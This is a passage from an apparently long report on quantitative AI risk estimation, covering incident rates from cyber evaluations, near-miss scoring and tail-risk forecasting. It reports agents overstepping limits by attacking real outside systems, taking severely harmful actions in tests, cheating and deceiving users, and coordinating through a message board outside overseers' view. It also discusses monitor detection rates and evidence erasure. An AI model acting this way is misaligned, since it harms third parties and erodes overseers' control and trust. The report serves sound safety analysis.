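| Anthropic: 3 incidents in 141,006 cyber evaluation runs | 2.5 | 0.8–5.0 | Incidents in further evaluations of the same kind |
| Anthropic: 4 incidents in about 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 0.0009 | 0.0003–0.0018 | Incidents across all such activity, if the mix stays the same |
| UK AISI: 10 problem runs out of 122 | 8,500 | 4,800–13,000 | Problem runs when similar models do this task with internet access |

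The first scan covered cyber evaluation runs in which Anthropic believed that Claude could have reached the internet, so its rate is the better basis for deciding whether to run another batch of cyber evaluations. That rate predicts 1.2 incidents in 50,000 such runs, while the rate from the wider search predicts 0.0005. Applying the higher rate to all 481 million transcripts would also be a mistake, because it would predict almost 12,000 incidents and Anthropic found four.

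The lower rate is useful for forecasting the total across the company. But it averages activities with very different risks, so the forecast becomes unreliable when the mix changes. If Anthropic doubled its cyber evaluations and changed nothing else, its total number of transcripts would hardly change, but it should expect about twice as many incidents of this kind. It is safer to estimate a rate for each class of activity, multiply each rate by the planned exposure and add up the results. All four incidents came from cyber evaluations, so the rest of the 481 million transcripts had none. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the incident rate for those remaining transcripts is about one in 160 million, if the search would have caught an incident there.

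Even within cyber evaluations, hours of active work may be a better unit than runs, because an agent that works all day has more chances to do damage than one that finishes in ten minutes. The seven runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Suppose the runs in the first scan averaged two hours, and the developer plans 50,000 runs of ten hours. If risk is proportional to time, it should expect about 6 incidents, rather than the 1.2 it would expect from counting runs. The risk per hour may also rise during a run, because an agent that has failed for nine hours could be more willing to try something drastic in the tenth. A developer can check this by recording how far into each run the first harmful action came.

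The UK institute's rate is higher still. It had 10 affected runs in 122, against Anthropic's 6 in 141,006, so its rate was about 1,900 times Anthropic's. That ratio doesn't measure relative carelessness, because the institute gave its agents internet access on purpose, while most of Anthropic's runs probably never offered the model a route to a real target. The institute also published figures for this evaluation because something had gone wrong in it. Evaluations in which nothing happened don't produce incident reports, so 8.5% overstates the rate for the institute's evaluations in general.

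A still narrower exposure gives a still higher rate. In Anthropic's simulated test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions at a rate of 80%. This can be consistent with 21% in the UK institute's runs and a few per 100,000 in Anthropic's own evaluations, because the 80% is for a model already in the unusual predicament of having an exercise it cannot solve within the intended limits. To forecast incidents from this rate, a developer has to multiply it by how often that predicament arises, which requires the broader logs.

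### Seven runs, four incidents

Four of the seven runs in Anthropic's incidents belong to one incident, in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same target each time. According to Anthropic, the model recognised that the target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. The names matched in all four runs, and a name match that misled the model in one run was likely to mislead it in the others. The last three runs therefore add little information about how often evaluations go wrong.

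The Poisson model assumes that events are independent, so counting the repeats as separate events would distort both the estimate and its apparent precision. In the first scan, counting six runs instead of three incidents raises the mean from 2.5 to 4.6 per 100,000. It also narrows the 90% interval, reducing the ratio of its upper bound to its lower bound from 6.5 to 3.8, even though the repeats add little information.

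Statisticians adjust for this kind of repetition with a design effect. If m runs form a cluster and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, the cluster provides about as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent runs. With four runs and an assumed correlation of 0.8, this is 4/3.4, or about 1.2. Counting the cluster as one incident is therefore a reasonable approximation, as long as the developer is forecasting incidents and not affected runs.

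The four incidents are not fully independent, because one outside partner built all of the misconfigured evaluations. An estimate of how often suppliers deliver a faulty environment would count them as one event and use the number of suppliers as the exposure. With ten suppliers (an invented number), one of which proved faulty, the Jeffreys prior gives 1.5/11, or about 14% per supplier. This figure is very uncertain, but counting by supplier accounts for the possibility that a new supplier will introduce a fault that affects thousands of runs at once. A rate per run would treat this as a small, separate risk in each run.

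### Missed incidents and growing use

If a search catches only a fraction r of incidents, T runs are as informative as rT runs with perfect detection. The posterior becomes Gamma(a + n, b + rT). Suppose a developer's monitor catches two-thirds of incidents and has found two in 100,000 runs. With a Jeffreys prior, the corrected rate is 2.5/66,667, or 3.75 per 100,000 runs, compared with 2.5 per 100,000 if the developer ignores the misses.

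The value of r is usually uncertain too. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact on its three main incidents, and they caught two. With a Jeffreys prior, this result gives an average detection probability of 63%, with a 90% interval from 24% to 94%. Correcting for missed incidents could therefore do anything from raising the estimated rate by 7% to quadrupling it. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 case, which worried Anthropic most. If severe incidents are harder to detect, a developer that assumes equal detection will underestimate their rate by more than that of other incidents. Planting known examples in the logs is a better way to measure r, provided some of them contain misleading reasoning.

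Anthropic's first scan missed one of the four known incidents because it left out some runs. Those runs were missing from both the exposure and the count, so the rate for the runs Anthropic did search may have been about right. The right correction is to add the fourth incident to the numerator and the omitted runs to the denominator, rather than to apply the same correction as above with r = 0.75. The estimate rises to about 3.2 per 100,000 if the omitted set was small, but could fall if it was large.

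Two separate searches of the same logs can also be used to estimate how many incidents both missed. Suppose one search finds 12 incidents and another finds 10, with 8 found by both. The second search found 8 of the first search's 12, which suggests that it finds about two-thirds of all incidents and that there are about 15 in total. The two searches together found 14, so they missed about one. This method, which ecologists use to count animals, assumes that the searches are independent. It would give 4 × 3/3 = 4 incidents for Anthropic, with none missed, but Anthropic's second search was not independent of its first.

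Even with perfect detection, counts rise when people use AI more. If agents cause two incidents in 1 million hours of work one year and nine in 5 million hours the next, the count has more than quadrupled while the rate has fallen from 2.0 to 1.8 per million hours. The developer should judge its safety measures by the rate and conclude that the agents are about as dependable as before. Its insurance, staffing and emergency response should be planned for the higher count. Public arguments over whether AI is "becoming more dangerous" often confuse the two measures.

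To judge whether a rate has changed, the developer can compare each period's share of the incidents with its share of the exposure. In this example, the second year has 5/6 of the exposure, so at a constant rate it should have about 9.2 of the 11 incidents. It had nine, so there is no sign of a change. This comparison is valid only if detection was the same before and after July 2026, which is unlikely.

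### Borrowing data from other models

Estimating each model's rate separately wastes information, but treating all models as identical ignores real differences between them. In the UK institute's evaluation, the separate estimates are 21% for Mythos 5, 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (one run in 35) and zero for the others, which is surely too low for a model with nine runs. Pooling all the runs gives every model a rate of 8%, which is surely too low for Mythos 5.

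A hierarchical model provides a compromise. It assumes that each model has its own rate and that these rates come from a common distribution, which the analyst estimates from all the data together. As a simplified version, suppose that the common distribution is Beta(0.8, 9.2), which has a mean of 8% and as much weight as ten runs. Updating it with each model's own record gives:

- Mythos 5: (0.8 + 9)/(10 + 43) = 18%
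- GPT-5.6 Sol: (0.8 + 1)/(10 + 35) = 4%
- a model with nine clean runs: 0.8/(10 + 9) = 4%
- a new model with no runs: 8%

The estimate for Mythos 5 stays close to the model's own record because it has plenty of runs, while the estimate for a model with few runs moves a long way towards the average. The estimate for the new model may be the most useful, since a developer has to make decisions about each model before having any incident data on it.

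If the common distribution were given the weight of 100 runs instead of ten, the estimate for Mythos 5 would drop to 12%. A full hierarchical model estimates this weight from how much the AI models differ, but seven AI models are too few to estimate it well. The Mythos 5 runs were also not all independent, so their effective number is smaller than 43, and the estimate for Mythos 5 should be closer to the average than the one calculated here.

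The same method works across companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates industry-average distributions for the failure rates of components at American reactors, and uses them in its risk models of individual plants. With a Jeffreys prior, an AI developer with 5,000 runs and no incidents would get an estimate of 10 incidents per 100,000 runs, which mostly reflects its lack of data. If the industry-average distribution were Gamma(1, 40,000), with a mean of 2.5 per 100,000 and the weight of 40,000 runs, the developer's estimate would be 1/45,000, or 2.2 per 100,000. But the AI industry has no such distribution yet. Companies would first have to agree on what counts as an incident, and even those that had found none would have to publish their exposure. If only companies with incidents published figures, the average would be too high.

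### Does each new model make the old data useless?

Someone might object that this approach treats AI models like pumps. Pumps of the same design will behave much the same next year, but a developer replaces its models every few months, and the new ones have different skills and training. On this view, three incidents from the spring are no evidence of how the model tested in the autumn will behave.

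The objection is partly right, but discarding the old data is an overreaction. A developer can multiply both the old incidents and the old exposure by a weight w between 0 and 1:

Gamma(a + w·n_old + n_new, b + w·T_old + T_new)

Suppose the old record is three incidents in 141,006 runs, and a new model causes two incidents in its first 20,000. With a Jeffreys prior, the estimated rate is 3.4 incidents per 100,000 runs if the old data get full weight and 12.5 if they get none. A weight of 0.2 counts the old record as 0.6 incidents in about 28,000 runs and gives 6.4. Discounting the old data lets the estimate respond quickly to the new model without relying on two incidents alone.

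The weight given to old data should depend on which part of the risk has changed. A faulty test environment doesn't become safer when a developer runs a new model in it, so old data on these environments remains mostly useful until someone repairs them. Data on a model's willingness to do harm becomes outdated faster. Anthropic's fourth incident involved an early version of an older model whose training used a very different mix of environments, so it should get a low weight in a forecast about the latest models.

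Differences between models also look small next to the other uncertainties. In Anthropic's replication, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions a little under three times as often as the newer models. In the UK institute's runs, its rate was about seven times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These differences matter when choosing a model, but the choice between Anthropic's two denominators changes the rate by a factor of more than 2,000. A developer concerned about comparability should therefore decide how to measure exposure before addressing the change of model.

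Discounting makes the estimate less certain but doesn't move it in any particular direction, so the estimate will lag behind the true rate if each generation is more capable of escaping than the last. The developer can test for this by checking whether each earlier model's rate predicted the next one's. If the forecasts were consistently too low, the developer needs to model a trend in the rate as well as apply a discount.

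### Public databases

A developer with little data of its own may turn to public collections of incident reports. The AI Incident Database gathers reports of cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, and groups them by case. The OECD's monitor groups reports less reliably; for example, it has duplicate entries for the Hugging Face attack. Neither collection includes a matching measure of exposure, so neither can supply a rate. Their counts also mix deepfakes, discrimination and faulty products with the much rarer cases of agents acting outside their limits.

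Someone has to sort the entries before a forecaster can use them. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate the severity and classify the cause of each incident in the AI Incident Database. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of this method on ten incidents. Two human reviewers with backgrounds in AI research first classified the incidents independently. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act. Four of the eight language models tested agreed with the reviewers' eventual consensus on the level of risk less than chance would predict.

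MIT's staff then rewrote the instructions, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the agreement between the humans on all five classifications. But the staff had developed the new instructions on the same ten incidents, and the humans had agreed so little about severity that matching them there shows little. MIT acknowledges that the sample is small and that the method needs testing on incidents not used to develop the instructions. It also plans to reclassify the whole database with the new model and instructions, so the recorded number of severe incidents could change suddenly even if the incidents themselves haven't.

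A small error rate can greatly distort the count of a rare category. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 incidents are severe, and that a classifier correctly labels 90% of those but also labels 5% of the others as severe. It will report about 93 severe incidents (45 + 47.5), nearly twice the real number, and more than half of them will be mistakes. Anyone using the tracker to forecast serious incidents should read the severe cases individually, which is feasible because there are few of them.

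One published model, fitted to the AI Incident Database, projects that the number of incidents recorded each year will grow 6- to 11-fold within five years, or 43% to 62% a year. It uses Poisson regression, in which the expected count is multiplied by a constant factor each year, except that the factor can change in 2021. In a test on 2022 to 2024, the model did not always beat a simple average of recent years, but it did much better than that average in 2024, when the count surged.

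That forecast is useful to a regulator deciding how many people it will need to read reports, but it is a poor guide to a developer's own risk. The model predicts recorded incidents, and one person compiled about half of the reports in the database. If that person stopped, the trend might break. The model also assumes that growth will continue indefinitely and that incidents are independent, although a famous case can prompt a wave of similar reports. Even if the projection were right and detection stayed constant, the risk per use would fall if AI use grew by more than 62% a year.

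### METR's list of incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 cases, is the closest thing to a shared record of misbehaving agents. It counts any case in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, including cheating on a test, so its definition of an incident is broader than this report's. METR collected the list for a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to confidential information on how the company used and monitored them, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

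That is far better access than any public database has, but a developer could not calculate a rate from the 44 cases. METR took 18 of them from its own tests of the models, picking the most interesting from more than 100 solutions that it had judged to be cheating. The companies shared two more anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, with 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic probably has more cases because it had published more detailed accounts, not because its models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

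The list is more useful for showing what kinds of behaviour occur. METR found both overreach and deception in 25 cases, and in five the agent took steps that might have fooled a user even on closer inspection. It found no case in which an agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased evidence from the logs. But an agent that erased the evidence well would be unlikely to appear on the list, so the rule of three cannot be used to conclude that at most 7% of incidents involve such behaviour. METR says that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

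The terms of the pilot add to this uncertainty. Companies could withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their confidential information, and they could redact or anonymise what they had shared. METR noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It stands by its conclusions that agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments of themselves but could not have made them hard to shut down. A few redactions need not undermine a judgement of that kind, but they would undermine a count of incidents because each missing case changes the total.

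METR tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026. Forecasters could estimate an incident rate from the results if METR also asked each company for the number of agent-hours in the period, the share of those hours that the company monitored, and every incident above a fixed level of severity, or a statement that there were none.

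## What do near misses say about a catastrophe that has never happened?

None of the AI incidents of 2026 did severe harm, so a developer that divides the number of catastrophes by the exposure gets a rate of zero. It can try to learn from the incidents that came close, but people disagree about what those incidents mean. In a post on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen listed three reactions to the Hugging Face attack, one worrying and two reassuring, and complained that few people were paying attention to the reassuring two.

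An early attack is evidence that incidents happen more often than expected, while a successful defence or a harmless outcome is evidence about what happens once an incident has begun. A developer can estimate how often incidents begin and how they turn out separately, then combine the estimates.

### An event tree with one branch

An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as an agent escaping from a test, and branches wherever a safeguard or a person can succeed or fail. According to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the first large-scale use was the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the probability of a catastrophic failure by combining the probabilities of smaller ones. The simplest tree for AI has a single branching point:

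catastrophe frequency = incident frequency × probability of severe harm given an incident

Suppose a developer expects one incident every two years, but four harmless ones happen in a year and it raises its estimate to four a year. It also needs a prior for the probability that an incident causes severe harm. Two possible priors are Beta(1, 1), which treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible and has a mean of 50%, and Beta(1, 99), which has a mean of 1%. Each harmless incident adds one to the second parameter.

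| Prior on severe harm | Severe events per year, before | Severe events per year, after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25 | 4 × 1/6 = 0.67 | 2.7 times |
| Beta(1, 99) | 0.5 × 1/100 = 0.005 | 4 × 1/104 = 0.038 | 7.7 times |

The incident frequency rises eightfold in both rows, so the difference comes from the prior on severe harm. Beta(1, 1) has the weight of two imaginary incidents, so four real ones reduce the probability of severe harm per incident to a third of what it was. Beta(1, 99) has the weight of 100, so four more reduce that probability by only 4%. A developer that initially thought an incident was unlikely to cause severe harm should therefore increase its estimate by a larger proportion, although the estimate remains much lower.

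The total can also fall. If the developer had only doubled its estimate of the incident frequency, to one a year, the Beta(1, 1) figure would have dropped from 0.25 to 0.17, while the Beta(1, 99) figure would have risen from 0.005 to 0.0096. Raising the estimate to four a year relies entirely on a single year's count. A Gamma(1, 2) prior on the frequency has the same mean of 0.5 and counts as much as two years of data. With that prior, four incidents in a year give an estimate of 1.7. The Beta(1, 1) figure then hardly changes, at 0.28, and the Beta(1, 99) figure roughly triples.

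So Cowen is right that the facts alone don't determine the net effect. But the harmless outcomes offset much of the bad news only if the developer already thought an incident was about as likely as not to cause severe harm. That is an odd belief about computer break-ins, which are common and rarely catastrophic. With a more sensible prior, the frequency of incidents raises the estimated risk more than their harmless outcomes lower it, so the developer should be more worried.

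### How much can be learned from four harmless outcomes?

If half of all incidents caused severe harm, four in a row would be harmless only 6% of the time, so four harmless incidents are decent evidence against a probability that high. If one incident in 100 caused severe harm, all four would be harmless 96% of the time, and if one in 1,000 did, 99.6% of the time. The likelihood ratio between those last two rates is 1.04, which is practically no evidence either way. But at four incidents a year, a rate of one in 100 means a catastrophe every 25 years, while one in 1,000 means a catastrophe every 250.

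By the rule of three, a developer would need about 3,000 harmless incidents to bring the upper limit on the probability of severe harm down to one in 1,000. At four incidents a year, that would take 750 years. Aviation has an even stricter target. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites the American rule that failures which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely must happen less than once per billion flight hours, or once in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Manufacturers have to calculate this figure from the failure rates of the parts, because they can't fly a new aircraft long enough to measure it.

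A developer can do something similar by adding branches to the tree. With invented numbers:

4 incidents a year × 0.5 (the agent breaks into an outside system) × 0.3 (the victim doesn't stop it in time) × 0.01 (the system is one whose failure would cause severe harm) = 0.006 severe events a year

The developer can then use each incident to update the branches that it tested. Cowen's point about the defence applies to the 0.3 probability that defences fail. If the developer's prior for that branch is Beta(3, 7), counting Hugging Face as one successful defence lowers the probability from 30% to 27%. But at least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing. Adding those as two failed defences gives Beta(5, 8), with a mean of 38%, which is higher than the 30% from before the summer. The lack of harm in these two cases depended on what the agents were trying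 to do and which systems they happened to reach, not on the victims' defences.

### How the nuclear regulator scores near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has analysed near misses in this way for decades. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). A precursor is an event that could have led to severe damage to a reactor's core if other things had also gone wrong. The main aim has been to estimate the combined risk from all American plants over a period, rather than the risk at each plant.

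As NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes, analysts rank events by the conditional probability of core damage, or by how much a fault increased that probability. To calculate it, they take an event tree for the plant, treat whatever failed as failed, and ask how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail as well. Suppose a plant loses outside power while one of its two backup generators is under repair. If the other generator has a 2% chance of failing and the last line of defence has a 5% chance, the event scores 0.02 × 0.05, or one in 1,000. (These probabilities are invented.)

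The NRC counts an event as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it scores at least one in 1,000. Most reports never get a score because the staff first screen out events such as a component failure where backups were still available. Plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, and the staff screened out 141 and analysed the other 24 (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*).

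An AI developer could score its own incidents this way. If it judges that one of four harmless incidents had a one in 200 chance of ending in severe harm, another one in 500, and the other two one in 1,000 each, the average is about one in 440, and the developer knows which incident to study first. A simple count of harms would record all four as zero. The NRC can draw on long records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail, but an AI developer would have to get most of its branch probabilities from expert panels, so its scores would rest mostly on opinion.

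Adding up precursor scores to estimate an accident frequency can also lead to double counting. The programme's first study, published in 1982, attempted such an estimate, according to *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*. Suppose that 1,000 agents escape during tests, and that two more barriers stand between them and a catastrophe. Each barrier fails 1% of the time, independently of the other, so the expected number of catastrophes is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.1. An analyst then scores the near misses:

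- The first barrier stops about 990 agents. Each of these events scores 0.0001, the chance that both barriers would fail, which makes 0.099 in total.
- About ten agents get past the first barrier. Each of these scores 0.01, the chance that the second would fail, which makes 0.1 in total.

The sum is 0.199, almost twice the correct 0.1. The analyst could get 0.1 either by scoring all 1,000 escapes at 0.0001 each or by scoring only the ten that got past the first barrier, at 0.01 each. Combining the two methods counts failures of the first barrier twice, once as events that happened and again as possibilities in the scores of the other 990 agents.

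The NRC's screening reduces this problem because it drops events that were no worse than an ordinary reactor shutdown. Its staff also remove candidates that another event already covers. That was the most common reason for the eight eliminations they made by judgement in the 2013 fiscal year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*. AI developers need to check for the same overlap. OpenAI's agents began their message board in May, took over the internal package service by early July and attacked Hugging Face a week later. A developer that scored each stage and added up the results would count one chain of events three times. It should score the chain once, at the stage that came closest to severe harm.

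### Why near misses reassure people

People without a scoring system tend to judge a near miss by how it ended. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants to assess the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one, and better than the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, participants decided whether a Mars rover should keep driving in dangerous weather. Those who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to take the risk, even though everyone had the same information about the probability of damage.

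A developer can still learn something from a harmless outcome. Participants in these experiments knew the probability of damage, so the rover's earlier luck gave them no reason to change their minds. An AI developer doesn't know the probability of severe harm, and harmless incidents are some evidence that it is low, but it is a mistake to treat four of them as strong evidence. To avoid this, a developer can write down what would have had to be different for each near miss to cause severe harm. A harmless outcome gives some reason for comfort if a further safeguard would also have had to fail, but very little if the agents would only have had to pick a different target.

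The people leading OpenAI's response didn't know about the message board when the company decided to resume cyber evaluations in early July, so they seem to have lacked information rather than drawn false comfort from what they knew.

### Barriers that fail together

Multiplying the probabilities along a tree is safe only if each one is conditional on the failures before it. People often treat the barriers as independent instead. Suppose that two barriers each fail 10% of the time. If they are independent, both fail 1% of the time. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is an expert hacker, which would get through each barrier 55% of the time, while an ordinary model would get through each 5% of the time. Each barrier still fails 10% of the time on average (0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05), but both fail 3.25% of the time (0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05²), more than three times as often as if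 they were independent. With three such barriers, the chance that all fail is 1.7%, compared with 0.1% under independence.

A near miss can reduce a developer's confidence in the barrier that worked. Suppose that an agent gets through the first barrier and the second stops it. The probability that the model is an expert hacker rises from 10% to 37%, so the estimated chance that the second barrier will fail next time rises from 10% to 23%. Someone who looked only at the second barrier's record would instead become more confident in it.

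A Bayesian network can represent such dependence. It is a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly influences, and each variable's probabilities depend on the values of the variables influencing it. The developer enters what it has observed and uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the other variables.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes how SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, used Bayesian networks to model nine kinds of cyberattack. In each model, the expected damage per year depends on the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The probability of success comes from a sequence of steps, such as getting into the victim's network and running malicious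 code there. The modellers first estimated the risk with little or no use of AI, then estimated how each factor would change with an AI system's scores on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

For one of the nine models, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their differences and estimated again. To scale this up, the modellers also had language models stand in for experts, and one human expert checked their answers for implausible values. A computer then repeatedly drew a random value from the range of estimates for each factor to produce a distribution for the total damage.

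In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time raised the expected damage above the level without AI. An AI system that could reliably do every task in the benchmarks raised it much further. No single factor explained the increase. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The simulated experts gave probabilities similar to the humans' but often predicted smaller increases in the quantities, and were more certain of their answers. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The models cover people who misuse AI, so they can't be applied directly to agents that attack on their own initiative, as those in the July attack did.

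Three of the people who worked on these models, including Malcolm Murray, also helped write Jackson and colleagues' account of a workshop with 22 experts, which describes several problems with such models. Most current risk models assume that their parameters are independent, although AI skills tend to improve together. Modelling the dependence properly takes a lot of work because the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 with five parameters to 45 with ten. The models also describe a single point in time, while attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. And since a model covers only the scenarios that someone thought to include, its total may be a lower bound on the risk, which can help a developer find the worst danger but can't show that a system is safe.

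These models are even harder to validate than an insurer's flood model, which can be checked against flood records, because the catastrophes in them have never happened and developers have documented the near misses poorly. The workshop's participants suggested checking parts of a model instead, for example by comparing its assumptions with trials that measure how much AI helps novice hackers. They also wanted several models of the same risk. Two models' estimates of annual damage may differ widely even when both show the same safeguard reducing it most. For now, a developer should trust these models more for choosing between safeguards than for setting an absolute level of risk. Using language models in place of experts adds another problem, because they may share the blind spots of the systems they are assessing.

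Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probability estimates with guarantees against unacceptable outcomes. Nobody can yet give such a guarantee about how an AI model will behave, because its internal workings come from training rather than from a design that engineers can inspect. A developer can more easily control the conditions in which the model runs. If it can't tell whether a branch has a probability of one in 100 or one in 10,000, it may be able to remove the branch, for instance by running a dangerous test on machines with no physical connection to the internet.

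### From a thousand tests to a million uses

A developer can directly measure how often a model does something harmful when it has the chance, which is one part of the tree. But tests are much smaller than real use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that is likely to comply with a dangerous request for one prompt in 100 million. A test with a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion customer prompts would contain about 100.

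Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast such failures before any have occurred. The method relies on the fact that a query which gets a safe answer can still have a small probability of getting a harmful one. It has four steps:

1. Estimate that probability, p, for each test query, by sampling many answers or by using the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words.
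2. Keep the ten queries with the highest p.
3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and plot it against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score higher. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maximums and minimums, suggests that the highest scores will often lie close to a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in real use.

Suppose that one test query in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by a third again with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries:

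| One query in | Has a chance of a harmful answer of at least |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A developer that sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no harmful answers. The forecast is that the worst of a million queries would get a harmful answer about one time in 15.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models that are now old. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72% across all their settings for the worst query. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. This advantage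 matters to a developer because a forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. The method was similarly successful at forecasting when a model would choose power-seeking answers, but only on artificial multiple-choice questions.

Schwarzer and Niekum explain two ways the straight line can fail. The trend may bend beyond the tested range, or real use may include a rare kind of input that is missing from the test. They tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, counting a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models, by a factor of about 60 in one case they chose to illustrate a large error. Their analysis also explains why Jones and colleagues' forecasts tended to be slightly too high. When real use resembles the test, random variation in the top few scores usually makes the method overestimate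 the risk slightly, but a kind of input missing from the test makes it underestimate the risk.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst scores stay close to the line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the forecast's average squared error by factors of 14 to 60. On the toxic prompts, the typical improvement was about threefold. The largest language model they trained had 8 billion parameters, so the approach is unproven for the models behind the 2026 incidents.

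Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that harmless-looking changes of wording can shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They also tested Llama 3.1-8B on 313 harmful questions. Its single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but when they asked each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. A developer that tests each question once, in one wording, therefore learns little about how the model will respond to millions of people.

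Extrapolation is weakest for incidents like the July attack. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their tests, and they assumed that queries in real use come from the same distribution as test queries. They also treated queries as independent, but OpenAI's agents left notes for one another, so one agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others did. Testing any number of agents one at a time would not have revealed this.

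## How should the probability of a sudden capability jump be revised?

A developer also has to forecast what its future models will be able to do, and the main worry is a capability jump. Whether a rise in ability counts as a jump depends on the earlier trend and on how widely results usually scatter around it. The developer should write down both before it sees the new results, because otherwise it can call almost any good result a jump or dismiss almost any jump as expected.

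Suppose the best score on some index of AI ability has been rising by an average of 7.5 points every six months, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If the gains follow a bell curve, they will exceed 11.6 points only 5% of the time, and the developer could define a jump as any gain above that. This definition produces a false alarm about once every 10 years. A developer that watches 20 unrelated benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm every six months, so it should be wary of a jump that appears on only one of them.

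### Comparing two trends

Suppose the developer gives a 10% probability to the hypothesis that progress has sped up to 12.5 points every six months, with the same scatter. The score then rises by 10.5 points. This is 1.2 standard deviations above the old trend's prediction and 0.8 below the faster trend's. The height of a bell curve at a distance of z standard deviations from its centre is proportional to e^(−z²/2), so

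likelihood ratio = e^(−0.8²/2) / e^(−1.2²/2) = e^0.4 ≈ 1.5

The prior odds of 1 to 9 become 1.5 to 9, a probability of about 14%. The gain was 40% larger than the old trend predicted, but it is weak evidence because it lies almost halfway between the two predictions. A gain of 14 points would have been 2.6 standard deviations above the old prediction and 0.6 above the faster one. The likelihood ratio would have been e^3.2, or about 25, and the probability would have risen to 73%.

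| Gain in six months | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the faster trend | Chance of a gain above 11.6 in the next six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before the result) | | 10% | 11% |
| 8 | 0.2 | 2% | 6% |
| 10.5 | 1.5 | 14% | 13% |
| 12.5 | 7.4 | 45% | 32% |
| 14 | 25 | 73% | 48% |

The last column is the forecast the developer needs. It combines a 5% chance of a gain above 11.6 points under the old trend with a 64% chance under the faster one. Even a developer certain of the faster trend should therefore put the chance of another gain that large at only 64%.

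These results depend heavily on the scatter. With a standard deviation of 5, the 14-point gain would have a ratio of only 2.2 and raise the probability to 20%.

Comparing only two hypotheses also gives far too much confidence in one of them when neither fits. A gain of 20 points favours the faster trend by about 3,000 to 1, even though it is three standard deviations above what that trend predicts. The developer should keep some probability for other explanations, such as a one-off leap or a change in how the testers produced the score. Suppose it gives these a prior probability of 5% and expects them to produce gains of around 10 points, with a standard deviation of 10. After a 20-point gain, the other explanations have a probability of 88% and the faster trend has 12%, so the developer should next check the test.

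### Finding a break in a series

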